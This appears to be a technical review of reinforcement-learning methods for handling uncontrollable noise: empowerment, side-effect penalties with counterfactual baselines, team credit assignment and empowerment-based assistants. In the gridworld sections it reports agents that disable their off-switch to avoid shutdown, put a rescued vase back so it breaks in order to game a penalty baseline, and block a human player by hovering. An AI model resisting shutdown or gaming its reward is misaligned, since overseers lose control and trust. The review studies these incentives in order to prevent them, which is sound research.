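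After leaving a, the agent can be at c after two steps and at d after one or three. The classifier is given k, so with K = 3 it doesn't have to distinguish c from d, and the smallest encoder merges them. But after four steps, the agent can be in any of the four states. It reaches c if it went right first and then left, and d if it went left first and then right. Its four-step empowerment from a is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but a reward computed on the merged description gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

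In this world, K = 4 is enough. Levine and colleagues prove that 2D² + D steps suffice to distinguish any two states that this kind of prediction can distinguish at all. For D = 3 that bound is 21 steps, far more than this world needs, but they also construct worlds in which the number of steps needed grows with the square of D.

In other worlds no value of K works. Suppose an agent at home can take a left loop or a right loop, each returning it home after three steps. When the agent starts at home, the classifier has to identify which loop it took, but because the classifier is given k, it never has to distinguish a loop's first stop from its second. After three steps the agent is home whichever loop it took. AC-State therefore merges the two stops on each loop, and its map can't show whether the next step leads home.

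Levine and colleagues fix this by also training the encoder so that a second model can predict the next description from the current one and the action. If the encoder gives the two stops the same description, that prediction becomes uncertain, so the encoder learns to separate them. Forward prediction alone would not be enough, because an encoder that gives every observation the same description makes the next description perfectly predictable. They prove that with unlimited data and a large enough K, the combination always recovers a correct controllable state in the block model.

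### Who collects the data

These guarantees also require that the recorded actions did not depend on the noise. If a robot moved left whenever a light behind it was bright, the light would help predict the action, and the encoder would keep information about the light. This is the same confounding as in the example of the robot that waves at cards.

Bastankhah and colleagues measured the effect in a two-dimensional maze with one noise variable. Their data-collecting policy combined movement towards a goal with movement in a fixed direction, and the size of the second movement depended on the noise. When the policy was 95 percent independent of the noise, AC-State's description largely left the noise out. The description included more of it at 60 percent independence, and more still at 20 percent.

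A designer who doesn't yet know which variables are noise can't easily write a policy that ignores them. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore let an agent collect its own data while it maximises empowerment through skills. They divide the state into three parts:

p(s'|s,a) = p(y'|y,w,a) × p(w'|w) × p(e'|e)

The agent controls the variables in y but not those in w or e. The variables in w, such as rain on the road, change how the agent's actions affect y, while those in e, such as static, do not.

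Their main theorem states that at least one way of maximising empowerment uses only skills that ignore e. The proof is an argument about replacing one policy with another:

1. The future noise develops in the same way under every skill, so by itself it carries no information about the skill.
2. If a set of skills reacts to the noise, the final values of y and w may reveal more about the skill for some final noise values than for others. Take the noise value e* for which they reveal the most.
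3. Replace each policy with one that ignores the real noise. The new policy imagines noise that ends in e* and acts as the old policy would on average.
4. The noise has no effect on y or w, so the new policy produces the same outcomes as the old one did when the noise really ended in e*. The skills are now at least as distinct as they were on average before.
5. The new policies may change over time, but a known theorem supplies a fixed policy with the same discounted visits to every state.

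A skill can therefore ignore e and still be optimal. The theorem doesn't rule out other optimal skills that react to e, so concluding that the learned description is free of noise requires more assumptions. The agent must choose the policies whose actions depend least on the state, its classifier must keep only what it needs to identify the skill, and every noise value must be reachable from every other.

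The classifier learns two descriptions. The forward description applies to the starting state and groups states that offer the same futures. The backward description applies to the final state and groups states that the same skills reach. For example, if a door is randomly open or locked when the agent gets to it, the two states have the same backward description because the same behaviour leads to both. They have different forward descriptions because the agent can only get through the open door. Existing methods usually learn one description for both purposes. In a small example, forcing two states with the same forward description to share a backward description reduced the agent's empowerment from 0.69 nats (1 bit) to 0.

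The two descriptions together can still miss a difference between states. In an example from Bastankhah and colleagues, two states differ only in the results of one action, which leads to a certain place with probability 0.2 from one state and 0.5 from the other. Two other actions reach more extreme outcomes, so an agent maximising empowerment never uses this one, and its description merges the states.

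One set of experiments added time-correlated Gaussian noise to three environments: a point moving in a maze, a simulated four-legged robot, and a simulated kitchen seen through a camera. METRA, an existing skill-discovery method, learned descriptions of the state that varied at least about a thousand times more with the real variables than with the noise. Agents that then learned tasks from these descriptions earned more reward than agents that learned from the raw, noisy state. Larger networks also learned descriptions that left out the noise, although training did not explicitly penalise keeping it.

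The noise in these experiments never affected the robots' movements, so the experiments test whether the method discards e but not whether it keeps w. The only baseline in the task results is the raw state, and Bastankhah and colleagues leave a broader comparison with other methods to future work.

### Video without action labels

Most video shows what happened but not which actions the agent took. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, describe a result by Misra and colleagues (2024) showing that, in the block model, no algorithm can in general learn the controllable state efficiently from observations alone. In a video of a robot and several pedestrians, for example, all of them move in regular ways, and the images don't show whose movements the robot's actions control. A system that guessed actions from the changes between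 frames could mistake a pedestrian's step for an action by the robot. The problem goes away if the noise is independent at each time step, because persistent changes then belong to the controllable part of the state.

Levine and colleagues separate the controllable variables from the rest of the state by comparing films of two agents that behave differently in the same surroundings. The pedestrians, which neither agent controls, move the same way in both films, but the controllable variables change differently. Suppose agent A turns left 80 percent of the time and agent B 30 percent, and a classifier has to guess which film a frame comes from. If it guesses A for every left turn and B for every right turn, it is correct (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 75 percent of the time. If it used only the pedestrians' positions, it would be correct 50 percent of the time. With enough data, the best classifier therefore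 learns to distinguish left from right and ignores the pedestrians.

Their full algorithm, CRAFT, extends this to longer sequences by grouping pairs of consecutive frames according to how likely each agent was to produce them. It has a guarantee on how much data it needs, but they have tested it only on a toy problem. The two agents must behave differently in every controllable state, and neither may react to the noise. The surroundings must also be the same for both. If one agent were filmed by day and the other at night, the classifier could tell the films apart by the daylight and treat daylight as something the agents control.

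### Control that depends on the situation

All these methods use a fixed division of the variables, but what an agent can control often changes from moment to moment. A robot arm can move a cube only while touching it. The cube belongs to x because the arm can sometimes affect it, so an agent rewarded for change in x is also rewarded when a person moves the cube while the arm is across the room. RIDE has this problem with any object that both the agent and someone else can move.

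Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence separately for each object and each situation:

C_j(s) = I(S'_j;A|S=s)

To estimate how much the agent's action affects object j, the method trains a model that predicts a normal distribution over the object's next state, S'_j, from the current state and the action. It then tries many random actions and measures how far each prediction lies from the average over all of them.

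Suppose the arm is next to the cube and pushes it half the time. A push moves the cube with probability 0.9, and otherwise the cube stays still. The influence is about 0.76 bits. When the arm is across the room, the influence is 0, even if a person is moving the cube at random. Seitzer and colleagues used the measure in simulated robotic tasks to provide an exploration bonus, guide the choice of exploratory actions, and select which experiences the agent should learn from more often.

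The measure covers only the next step, so an arm two steps from the cube gets no credit for being able to reach it. A designer could use this measure to decide when a change in the cube should count, and use longer-range empowerment to draw the arm towards the cube.

### The traffic light

A traffic light on a timer is exogenous because cars cannot affect it, so a method that keeps only the smallest controllable state would discard it along with the noise. Suppose crossing on green earns 1 point, crossing on red loses 10 and waiting earns 0, and the light is green half the time. A driver who sees the light can average 0.5 points per junction by crossing only on green. A driver who cannot see it would average (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 by always crossing, and so does best by waiting forever and earning 0.

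Two recent papers study problems in which the uncontrollable part contains most of what an agent has to learn. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, call them partially controllable decision processes. In one example, the operator of a reservoir chooses how much water to release:

next level = present level + inflow − release

An agent may need to observe variables it can't control. A reservoir's inflow depends on the weather, but its operator needs to track it to prevent floods. Similarly, small investors can't move share prices but need to know them.

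Maran and colleagues assume that the agent already knows how its own actions work and has to learn only the exogenous part of the state, such as the weather. The agent then needs no exploration bonus, because it observes the exogenous part whatever it does. They bound the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses while learning. Unlike the bound for a standard method for general problems, theirs has a leading term that grows at most logarithmically with the number of controllable states and actions. With 100 controllable states and 10 actions, this term is smaller by a factor of about √1000 ≈ 32.

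Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, reach a similar conclusion for problems such as ordering stock under uncertain demand. They also show that this conclusion fails if the agent doesn't know the reward function or the effects of its actions. Most agents with intrinsic rewards are in that position, since they are still learning what they control.

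Dietterich and colleagues remove only the part of the *reward* that depends on e alone. Their agents still see e, and the points for crossing a junction stay in R_end because they depend on both the car and the light. Liang and colleagues criticise this approach for producing poor policies by ignoring exogenous states, which would be correct if the agents couldn't see e.

Removing uncontrollable variables from the starting state can also distort an intrinsic reward. Suppose a traffic light is red half the time, a barrier blocks the car on red, and the agent chooses between going and waiting equally often. If the starting state includes the light, the agent's action provides 1 bit of information about the car's next position on green and 0 on red, an average of 0.5 bits. If the designer removes the light, blocked moves look like random failures and the average drops to about 0.31 bits. The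 agent also can't tell when it has control.

Removing the light from the *outcome* is safer. Under the factorisation, the next colour is independent of the action and the car's next position, given the present state, so removing it leaves the mutual information for a single step unchanged. Over several steps, removing the light can lower the mutual information. Suppose the agent chooses before a random light comes on, and the light then keeps its colour until the end. The car's final position alone carries 0.31 bits about the choice. Including the light in the outcome raises this to 0.5 bits, because if the light is green and the car hasn't moved, the agent must have chosen to wait.

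| Where the variable appears | Static | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a single step | Discard | Discard |
| Outcome of several steps | Discard | Keep, or accept a lower estimate |
| Starting state for the reward | Discard | Keep |
| What the policy sees | Discard | Keep |
| Model used for planning | Discard | Keep |
| Task reward that depends on it alone | Discard | Discard |

The block model can't make this distinction because it assumes that nothing exogenous affects the controllable state. The three-part division of Bastankhah and colleagues allows the distinction, since the light belongs to w. At the barrier, the forward description has to separate red from green, because going and waiting have different results only when the light is green.

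They also prove that the backward description distinguishes all values of y and w, but this proof doesn't cover traffic lights. It assumes that y and w change deterministically and that, for any two final states, some starting state can lead to both in exactly n steps. A deterministic light's starting colour fixes its colour n steps later, so no starting state can lead to both a red and a green ending.

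To check whether an exogenous variable belongs to w, a designer can train two models to predict x' from x and a randomly chosen action, and give one of them the variable as an extra input. If that model predicts new data better, the variable affects what the actions do, and the agent should keep observing it. The data must include situations in which the variable matters. If the light was green every time the car reached it, the test will not distinguish the light from irrelevant noise such as static.

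## Comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise

Classifying variables as controllable or exogenous isn't enough to determine who caused a particular change. If a robot arm and a person can both move a cube, we can't tell from its new position which of them moved it. A counterfactual baseline addresses this by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently or not at all, since a change that occurs in both cases was not caused by the agent.

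Researchers in AI safety developed these baselines for penalties. A robot whose task is to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because its reward doesn't mention vases. Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, so they subtract a general penalty for side effects:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s',b)

Here s' is the new state, b is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty. If b is badly chosen, the penalty has the same flaw as a reward for change, because it counts changes the agent did not cause. The agent then has a reason to prevent those changes.

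### Three baselines in one building

Suppose a robot earns 20 points if it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt within ten steps. Another belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer.

- Step 1: the robot opens a door and walks through.
- Step 2: the wind knocks over a lamp, unless the robot closes the door.
- Step 3: the robot takes the vase off the belt.
- Step 4: the vase falls and breaks if it is still on the belt.
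- Step 5: the customer eats the sushi, unless the robot takes it away.

The penalty is 1 point per step for each object (vase, lamp or sushi) whose condition differs from the baseline. The *starting-state* baseline is the building before step 1. The *inaction* baseline is the building as it would be by now if the robot had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the building as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The total penalties are:

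| Plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Stepwise with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the vase, close the door, leave the sushi | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, but take the sushi away | 0 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, but put the vase back on the belt | 12 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, but leave the door open | 15 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

The designer wants the plan in the top row, but no baseline gives it the lowest penalty. With the starting-state baseline, the robot loses 6 points because the customer has eaten, and it can avoid this loss by taking the meal away. With the inaction baseline, the robot loses a point at every step from step 4 on because the vase it rescued would be broken if it had done nothing. It scores higher by collecting its 20 points and putting the vase back, so that the vase breaks at step 5.

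The stepwise baseline removes both incentives but misses delayed effects. When the wind knocks over the lamp, the robot's latest action is to do nothing. Skipping that action would change nothing, so the robot isn't penalized for the fallen lamp. Closing the door makes an immediate difference, so the robot loses a point for it.

The usual fix is for the agent to simulate doing nothing after its action, simulate doing nothing after skipping it, and compare the two futures. In the last column, the penalty for each action is the number of objects that end up different. Opening the door now adds 1 point immediately, and closing it afterwards adds another point instead of removing the first. If the penalty counted only losses, closing the door would add nothing and both plans would total 1 point, so the robot would still have no reason to save the lamp.

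The belt example comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), and the door example comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). The later paper recommends returning to the inaction baseline because of the door example. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reject both options in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They want an agent to undo the side effects of its task, such as an open door, but not the task's intended results, such as an intact vase. They call for a new baseline because the inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both, while the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to undo either.

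### Measuring lost options

Counting changed objects treats a broken vase like a moved chair. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder it has become to reach other states. The reachability R(x;y) of state y from state x is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best route takes and γ is a number just below 1. The penalty is

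d(s',b) = average over all states y of max( R(b;y) − R(s';y), 0 )

Suppose a room contains two vases, each whole or broken, and γ is 1, so travel time doesn't matter. All four combinations are reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase makes two of the four combinations unreachable, for a penalty of 2/4 = 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 3/4 = 0.75. An older measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the other.

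*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaces states with goals. Let Q_i(s,a) be the total future reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

penalty(s,a) = ∑ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s,a) / ∑ Q_i(s,∅)

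The goals can be random. A crate wedged in a corner hinders every goal that involves moving it, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to leave the crate free. In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, five random goals were enough. Dividing by ∑ Q_i(s,∅) keeps λ comparable between environments. If completing the task ends the episode, the agent gives up every other goal and the fraction equals 1. A task worth 1 point then yields 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

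The penalty counts gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that does this can pursue more goals than one that people switch off, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

Both measures resemble empowerment, but an empowerment reward has no baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would give an agent a reason to take the sushi, because an uneaten dish offers more possibilities. Penalising a drop in empowerment relative to a baseline would not be enough either. An agent that took the sushi off the belt and let a vase break in its place could end up with as many options as before, though different ones.

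### What the gridworlds showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline in small grids and scored the results from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi world, where an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the inaction baseline and γ below 1, it scored 0 in the vase world because the agent put the vase back. The stepwise baseline with look-ahead did well in both worlds. In a third world, where the agent has to push a box out of its way, the older measure scored 0 with every baseline, and relative reachability scored close to 1.

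These are best-case results. The researchers chose the weight β separately for each penalty and world, using a score of true performance hidden from the agent. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline and tested versions of their penalty in five worlds. Every version kept the agent from wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. The other three worlds separated them:

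| Version | Leaves its off-switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase in safety | Lets a passing pallet through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with look-ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline without look-ahead | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | No | No | Yes |

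The off-switch example shows how large a delayed effect can be. The episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps. If a goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The comparison without look-ahead therefore penalizes avoiding shutdown by 1 point, when the full difference is 250.

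In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues isolated the baseline's effect by adding it to a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. The agent took the sushi in every episode without the baseline and never with it. When a neural network estimated the reward, the baseline cut the rate of taking the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other worlds.

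Later researchers have mostly changed what the penalty measures or how much weight it gets, and the changes described here leave open what doing nothing should mean. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only harmful differences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies attainable utility to an agent's beliefs about the state, for cases where the agent cannot observe everything, and gives the resulting caution priority over the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

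### Noise in the comparison

A counterfactual baseline excludes exogenous noise only if both versions of the world contain the same noise. Suppose an agent in the TV room presses a button, and its simulator draws a new random picture for the world where it doesn't press the button. The two pictures differ 15 times out of 16, and when they do, the agent appears to have changed the screen. If the simulator reuses the real picture, the difference is 0. Attainable utility avoids the problem by comparing expected values, which average over the pictures and so are the same with and without the press.

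Reusing the noise doesn't help when small disturbances grow. Lindner and colleagues give the example of the weather, which an agent can eventually change just by moving around. In a chaotic environment, every ordinary action therefore produces a large difference from the baseline. A heavy penalty makes the agent do nothing, while a light one lets it act but may also let it cause real damage. An agent that predicts better foresees more of these differences, so it has more reason to stay still. Describing the state coarsely only partly helps, because a change in the weather shows up in a coarse description too. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their baseline removes the incentive to interfere, but only in deterministic environments.

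A designer could turn the penalty into an intrinsic reward for how far the outcome differs from the baseline. The agent would then get nothing for a television that changes by itself, but it would be rewarded for noise that it sets off. In the remote room, if the baseline is the blank screen that results from doing nothing, every random picture differs from it by 4 units of squared distance. The agent receives those 4 units whenever it calls up a picture, so it always presses for pictures, as it would under a reward for remaining entropy.

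### Difference rewards for teams

In a team, much of the noise in an agent's reward comes from the other agents. Suppose 100 delivery robots share a score equal to the number of parcels they deliver, and each robot delivers its parcel half the time. The other 99 robots contribute a variance of 99 × 0.25 = 24.75 to the score, while one robot's own choice contributes 0.25. A robot learning from the score has to detect its own effect, which accounts for only 1 percent of the variance.

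*Difference rewards* subtract what the team would have earned without the agent:

D_i = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

Here G is the team's score. If the default is to stay idle, a robot earns 1 for delivering its parcel and 0 otherwise, whatever the others do. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the formula two aims. *Learnability* means that other agents have little influence on an agent's reward. *Factoredness* means that whatever raises an agent's own reward also raises the team's score, as long as the other agents' actions stay fixed.

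Factoredness holds because the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action, so it cancels when the agent compares two actions. *COSAC* (2026) extends this to teams whose members act in turn, where later agents can respond to earlier ones. Its subtracted term can depend on what teammates did before the agent's turn, but not on the agent's own action or anything that happens afterward.

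Difference rewards can give agents good incentives and still divide credit unfairly. If two robots together carry a piano worth 10 points and neither can lift it alone, each has a difference reward of 10, so the credits add up to 20. If they push a box worth 10 points that either could have moved alone, each has a difference reward of 0. Shapley values, from game theory, average each agent's contribution over every order in which the team could assemble, and give each robot 5 points in both cases. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that Shapley values take more computation because they average over more counterfactuals.

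The choice of default action matters here too. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes *aristocrat utility*, which needs no default because it subtracts the average score over the actions the agent might have taken. A robot that delivers half the time then earns +0.5 for delivering and −0.5 for not delivering. This average is harder to compute when actions are continuous. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the default at random from the agent's past actions.

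### Skill and luck

A single agent faces the same problem when chance affects its return, the total reward it collects. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits the return into a part the agent caused and a part it didn't. Suppose someone buys a $2 lottery ticket half the time, and each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1,000,000. Buying is worth −$1 on average and not buying is worth $0, so the person's expected return is −$0.50. A winner gains $999,998, which is the sum of the expected −$0.50, another −$0.50 from the decision to buy, and $999,999 from luck.

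To credit an action, learning algorithms usually take the return they received and subtract only the return they expected before acting. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that also subtracts the effect of luck that becomes visible later. In its example, Alice plays football badly with children she has never met, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected even odds, the usual method credits her actions with +1. Suppose a team with Megan in it wins 95 percent of its games. The expected result is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and subtracting it from +1 reduces Alice's credit to 0.1.

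Using hindsight is safe only if the information does not reveal what the agent did. Let Φ be a summary of the whole episode and V(s,Φ) the expected return given the state and that summary. The credit for an action is

return − V(s,Φ)

Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the summary Φ is independent of the action given the state, using this credit does not bias learning, and the credit's average square is no larger than with the ordinary baseline. As with the hindsight vector in curiosity, training penalises the network that produces Φ if another network can predict the action from it. If Φ fully reveals the action, V predicts the return perfectly, so every action gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing.

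They saw a milder version of this in a simple task where the agent had to match a number it was shown and random noise disturbed its reward. Their method far outperformed the ordinary one when the noise was strong. It did worse with very little noise than with strong noise, because the summary kept some information about the action and the agent attributed part of its own success to chance.

In a harder test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next and open a door in the last. Opening the door earned 1 point and each apple earned either 1 or 10 at random, so the apples together were worth between 10 and 100 points. An ordinary agent needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80 percent of the time, while the agent with the hindsight baseline learned much sooner.

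*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) goes further by simulating alternatives to individual actions. It tests this method in a world where the agent chooses between a skill branch, where its last action decides whether it wins 1 point, and a luck branch, where a fair coin decides. An agent acting at random averages 0.5 on both, so the usual comparison of expected returns gives the choice of branch no credit, even when the agent goes on to win by skill. The counterfactual method gives that choice more credit on a winning skill path than on the luck path, and it gives the last action on the luck path no credit. It also learned faster than earlier methods, but only in small worlds with few states.

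The simulation needs an assumption about whether chance events would have turned out the same if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the agent wins on the luck branch, and we want to know what would have happened if it had taken the other last action. If the coin would have landed the same way, the agent would have won anyway, so its action gets no credit. If the other action would have meant a new toss, the expected result was 0.5, so the action gets a credit of 0.5. Both assumptions predict the same frequencies of wins and losses, so no amount of data can show which is right.

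Li and colleagues assume a new toss. This is harmless for learning, because the credits for wins and losses average to 0 under either assumption, but the choice matters when judging a single win.

### The hidden coin

Counterfactual and informational measures can give opposite results for the same action. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, heads or tails with equal probability. The agent can't see the coin and either turns it over or leaves it, and then somebody lifts the cup.

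Turning the coin changes the result every time. But as with the push-button lamp, while the coin's first side is unknown, the result is heads half the time whatever the agent does. The mutual information and the agent's empowerment are therefore 0, and setting the action from outside doesn't change this.

If the first side is known, the information is 1 bit. The coin's first side is noise that interacts with the action, which is exactly what the proof that independent noise cancels excludes. If heads pays 1 point, the three comparisons are:

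| | First side hidden | Known to be heads | Known to be tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often turning changes the result | Always | Always | Always |
| Information about the action | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average gain from turning | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The informational verdict is the right one for control. An agent that can't see the first side can't produce heads on purpose, so it has no control over the result. But it matters who knows the first side. If only a bystander saw it, the bystander can work out what the agent did, and a calculation that includes the first side gives 1 bit, even though the agent still can't choose heads.

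When credit is used for learning, the average gain matters. If the agent can't see which side the coin starts on, neither action is better on average, so the algorithm should not make either more likely. If the agent can see the starting side, it should learn to turn the coin over when it shows tails and leave it when it shows heads.

Blaming an agent for a particular result requires comparing that result with what would have happened otherwise. If the agent turned the coin and somebody lost a bet on it, the agent's action made the difference, because the coin would otherwise have shown the other side. This is true even if nobody ever learns which side was showing before the turn. Whether the agent was *at fault* is a separate question, for which it does matter that the agent could not have known.

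The coin also shows a limit of the hindsight method. Mesnard and colleagues prove that V's counterpart for each action gives the correct counterfactual return, but only if variables that are independent in the data are also causally unconnected. The coin violates this condition. Suppose the summary Φ is the coin's final side, which is independent of the action even though the action affects it. Whenever the final side is heads, the return is 1 after either action, so the method implies that acting differently would have made no difference, when in fact it would have produced tails. Learning is unaffected, since neither action is better on average, but when an agent did cause a loss, the method would indicate that it didn't. The final side is exactly independent of the action only if the coin is fair. If the first side were heads 60 percent of the time, the final side would carry about 0.03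 bits of information about the action.

### What counts as doing nothing

Every counterfactual baseline needs a prediction of what would have happened without the action. In 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the perfect simulator with the agent's own records of what happened when it did nothing. They assumed that nothing would change in states where the agent had never tried doing nothing. The results in their gridworlds were similar to those with the simulator. In a busier environment, an agent that seldom does nothing would have few such records, and the assumption would often be wrong.

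The designer must also decide what counts as doing nothing, which can be harder than predicting its effects. Lindner and colleagues observe that a car on a motorway crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe how this affects a stepwise baseline on a winding road. The baseline at every moment is a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

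Researchers disagree about whether a default has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues think it should be, because the penalty pulls the agent towards it. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues argued that a default should only describe what happens without the agent, because a bad result that would have happened anyway is not the agent's side effect. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related distinction between a default for measuring an agent's impact and one for judging its performance. A realistic default, even a disastrous one, is enough for deciding what an agent caused, but the default for deciding how it should behave when in control must also be safe.

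Some environments have no idle action. On the podcast AXRP, Turner described an agent that must keep moving down a branching tree, closing off some options with every step. He suggested that a good default keeps the agent able to pursue whatever goal people later give it, though he doubted that this was the full story. One candidate he offered was a policy that keeps as many goals as possible achievable. This policy would steer the agent around the crate, but it would also make the agent take the sushi off the belt.

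## Rewarding an assistant for another person's control

An empowerment reward can also measure somebody else's control. An assistant usually guesses what a person wants and helps with that, but if it guesses wrong, it may get in the person's way. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding the assistant for the person's ability to affect their surroundings instead. In the paper's example, a robot operates four doors and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that wrongly guesses B opens only B, while one that estimates the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

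The formula for empowerment stays the same, except that A now stands for the person's actions. The assistant's own movements and other people's can become noise.

### Three assistants in a hallway

Suppose a person has to leave a hallway with two doors, one of them locked. They are equally likely to try either handle first, but always end up in the same room, so they control 0 bits. Meanwhile, they make one of eight gestures at random, which leaves no trace.

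- The first assistant unlocks the second door.
- The second leaves the door locked and moves the furniture into one of 16 arrangements at random.
- The third also leaves the door locked, and writes the person's gesture in a log.

If the outcome includes the person's room, the furniture and the log, the values in bits are:

| Assistant | Outcome entropy | Remaining entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
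| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlocks the door | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves the furniture | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Logs the gesture | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A reward for outcome entropy favours the assistant that moves furniture. Under a reward for mutual information between the person's actions and the outcome, that assistant earns nothing, because the person's actions don't affect where the furniture ends up. But the assistant that keeps a log earns three times as much as the one that unlocks the door, for the same reason that an agent can earn empowerment from a notebook nobody reads. The designer can prevent this only by leaving the log out of the outcome.

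The assistant's movements are noise only if the person doesn't direct them. Suppose the second assistant instead chose among eight arrangements according to the person's gesture. The furniture would then carry 3 bits about the person's actions, and the person could choose the arrangement. A calculation that took the assistant's movements as given would miss this control, because the gesture adds no information about the arrangement once we know where the assistant put the furniture.

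### Variance as a substitute for empowerment

In a small grid world, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 paths and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. Final states can't be counted this way in continuous worlds, so there they simulated random paths from the current state and used the variance of the final states as a proxy. The proxy is fast enough to compute while a person is playing, but it also includes variance caused by noise.

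Du and colleagues state that the proxy assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere and that actions have large effects compared with the noise. Suppose a copilot can keep an aircraft in calm air or let it drift into gusts. Either way, the pilot's steering spreads the aircraft's final position with a variance of 1. Turbulence adds 0.01 in calm air and 9 in the gusts, so the proxy is 1.01 in calm air and 10 in the gusts. If both effects are normally distributed, the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.01) ≈ 3.33 bits in calm air and ½ log₂(1 + 1/9) ≈ 0.08 bits in the gusts. The proxy would therefore reward the copilot for drifting into the gusts, where the pilot has almost no control.

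The experiments did not test this case. In the grid world, a simulated person walked towards a goal while an assistant moved blocks that were too heavy for the person. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with the person trapped in a corner and 100 with the person trapped in the centre. These are the success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials:

| Assistant's method | Corner | Centre |
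|---|---|---|
| Guess between two goals, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Guess between two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Guess among all squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Guessing the person's goal was the best method when the list of possible goals was short and correct. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the mistake lasted for the rest of the trial.

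The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags could override the player's commands. It earned a reward for successful landings and, in one version, a small bonus for the variance of the lander's final position over ten random paths. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each version. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time without the bonus and 33 percent with it. The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the lander, which made it easier to steer. When the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the lander hovering and prevented the player from landing.

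Some of the tests included noise, but only in the pilot's behavior. One simulated pilot chose a wrong action 30 percent of the time, and the bonus raised its success rate from 8.5 to 30.7 percent. No test gave the copilot a choice between calm and turbulent surroundings.

The proxy also doesn't separate the person's influence from the assistant's. In the grid world, the count of final states included the positions of the blocks, which only the assistant could move. In Lunar Lander, the player and copilot controlled the same craft.

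### Counting another agent's choices

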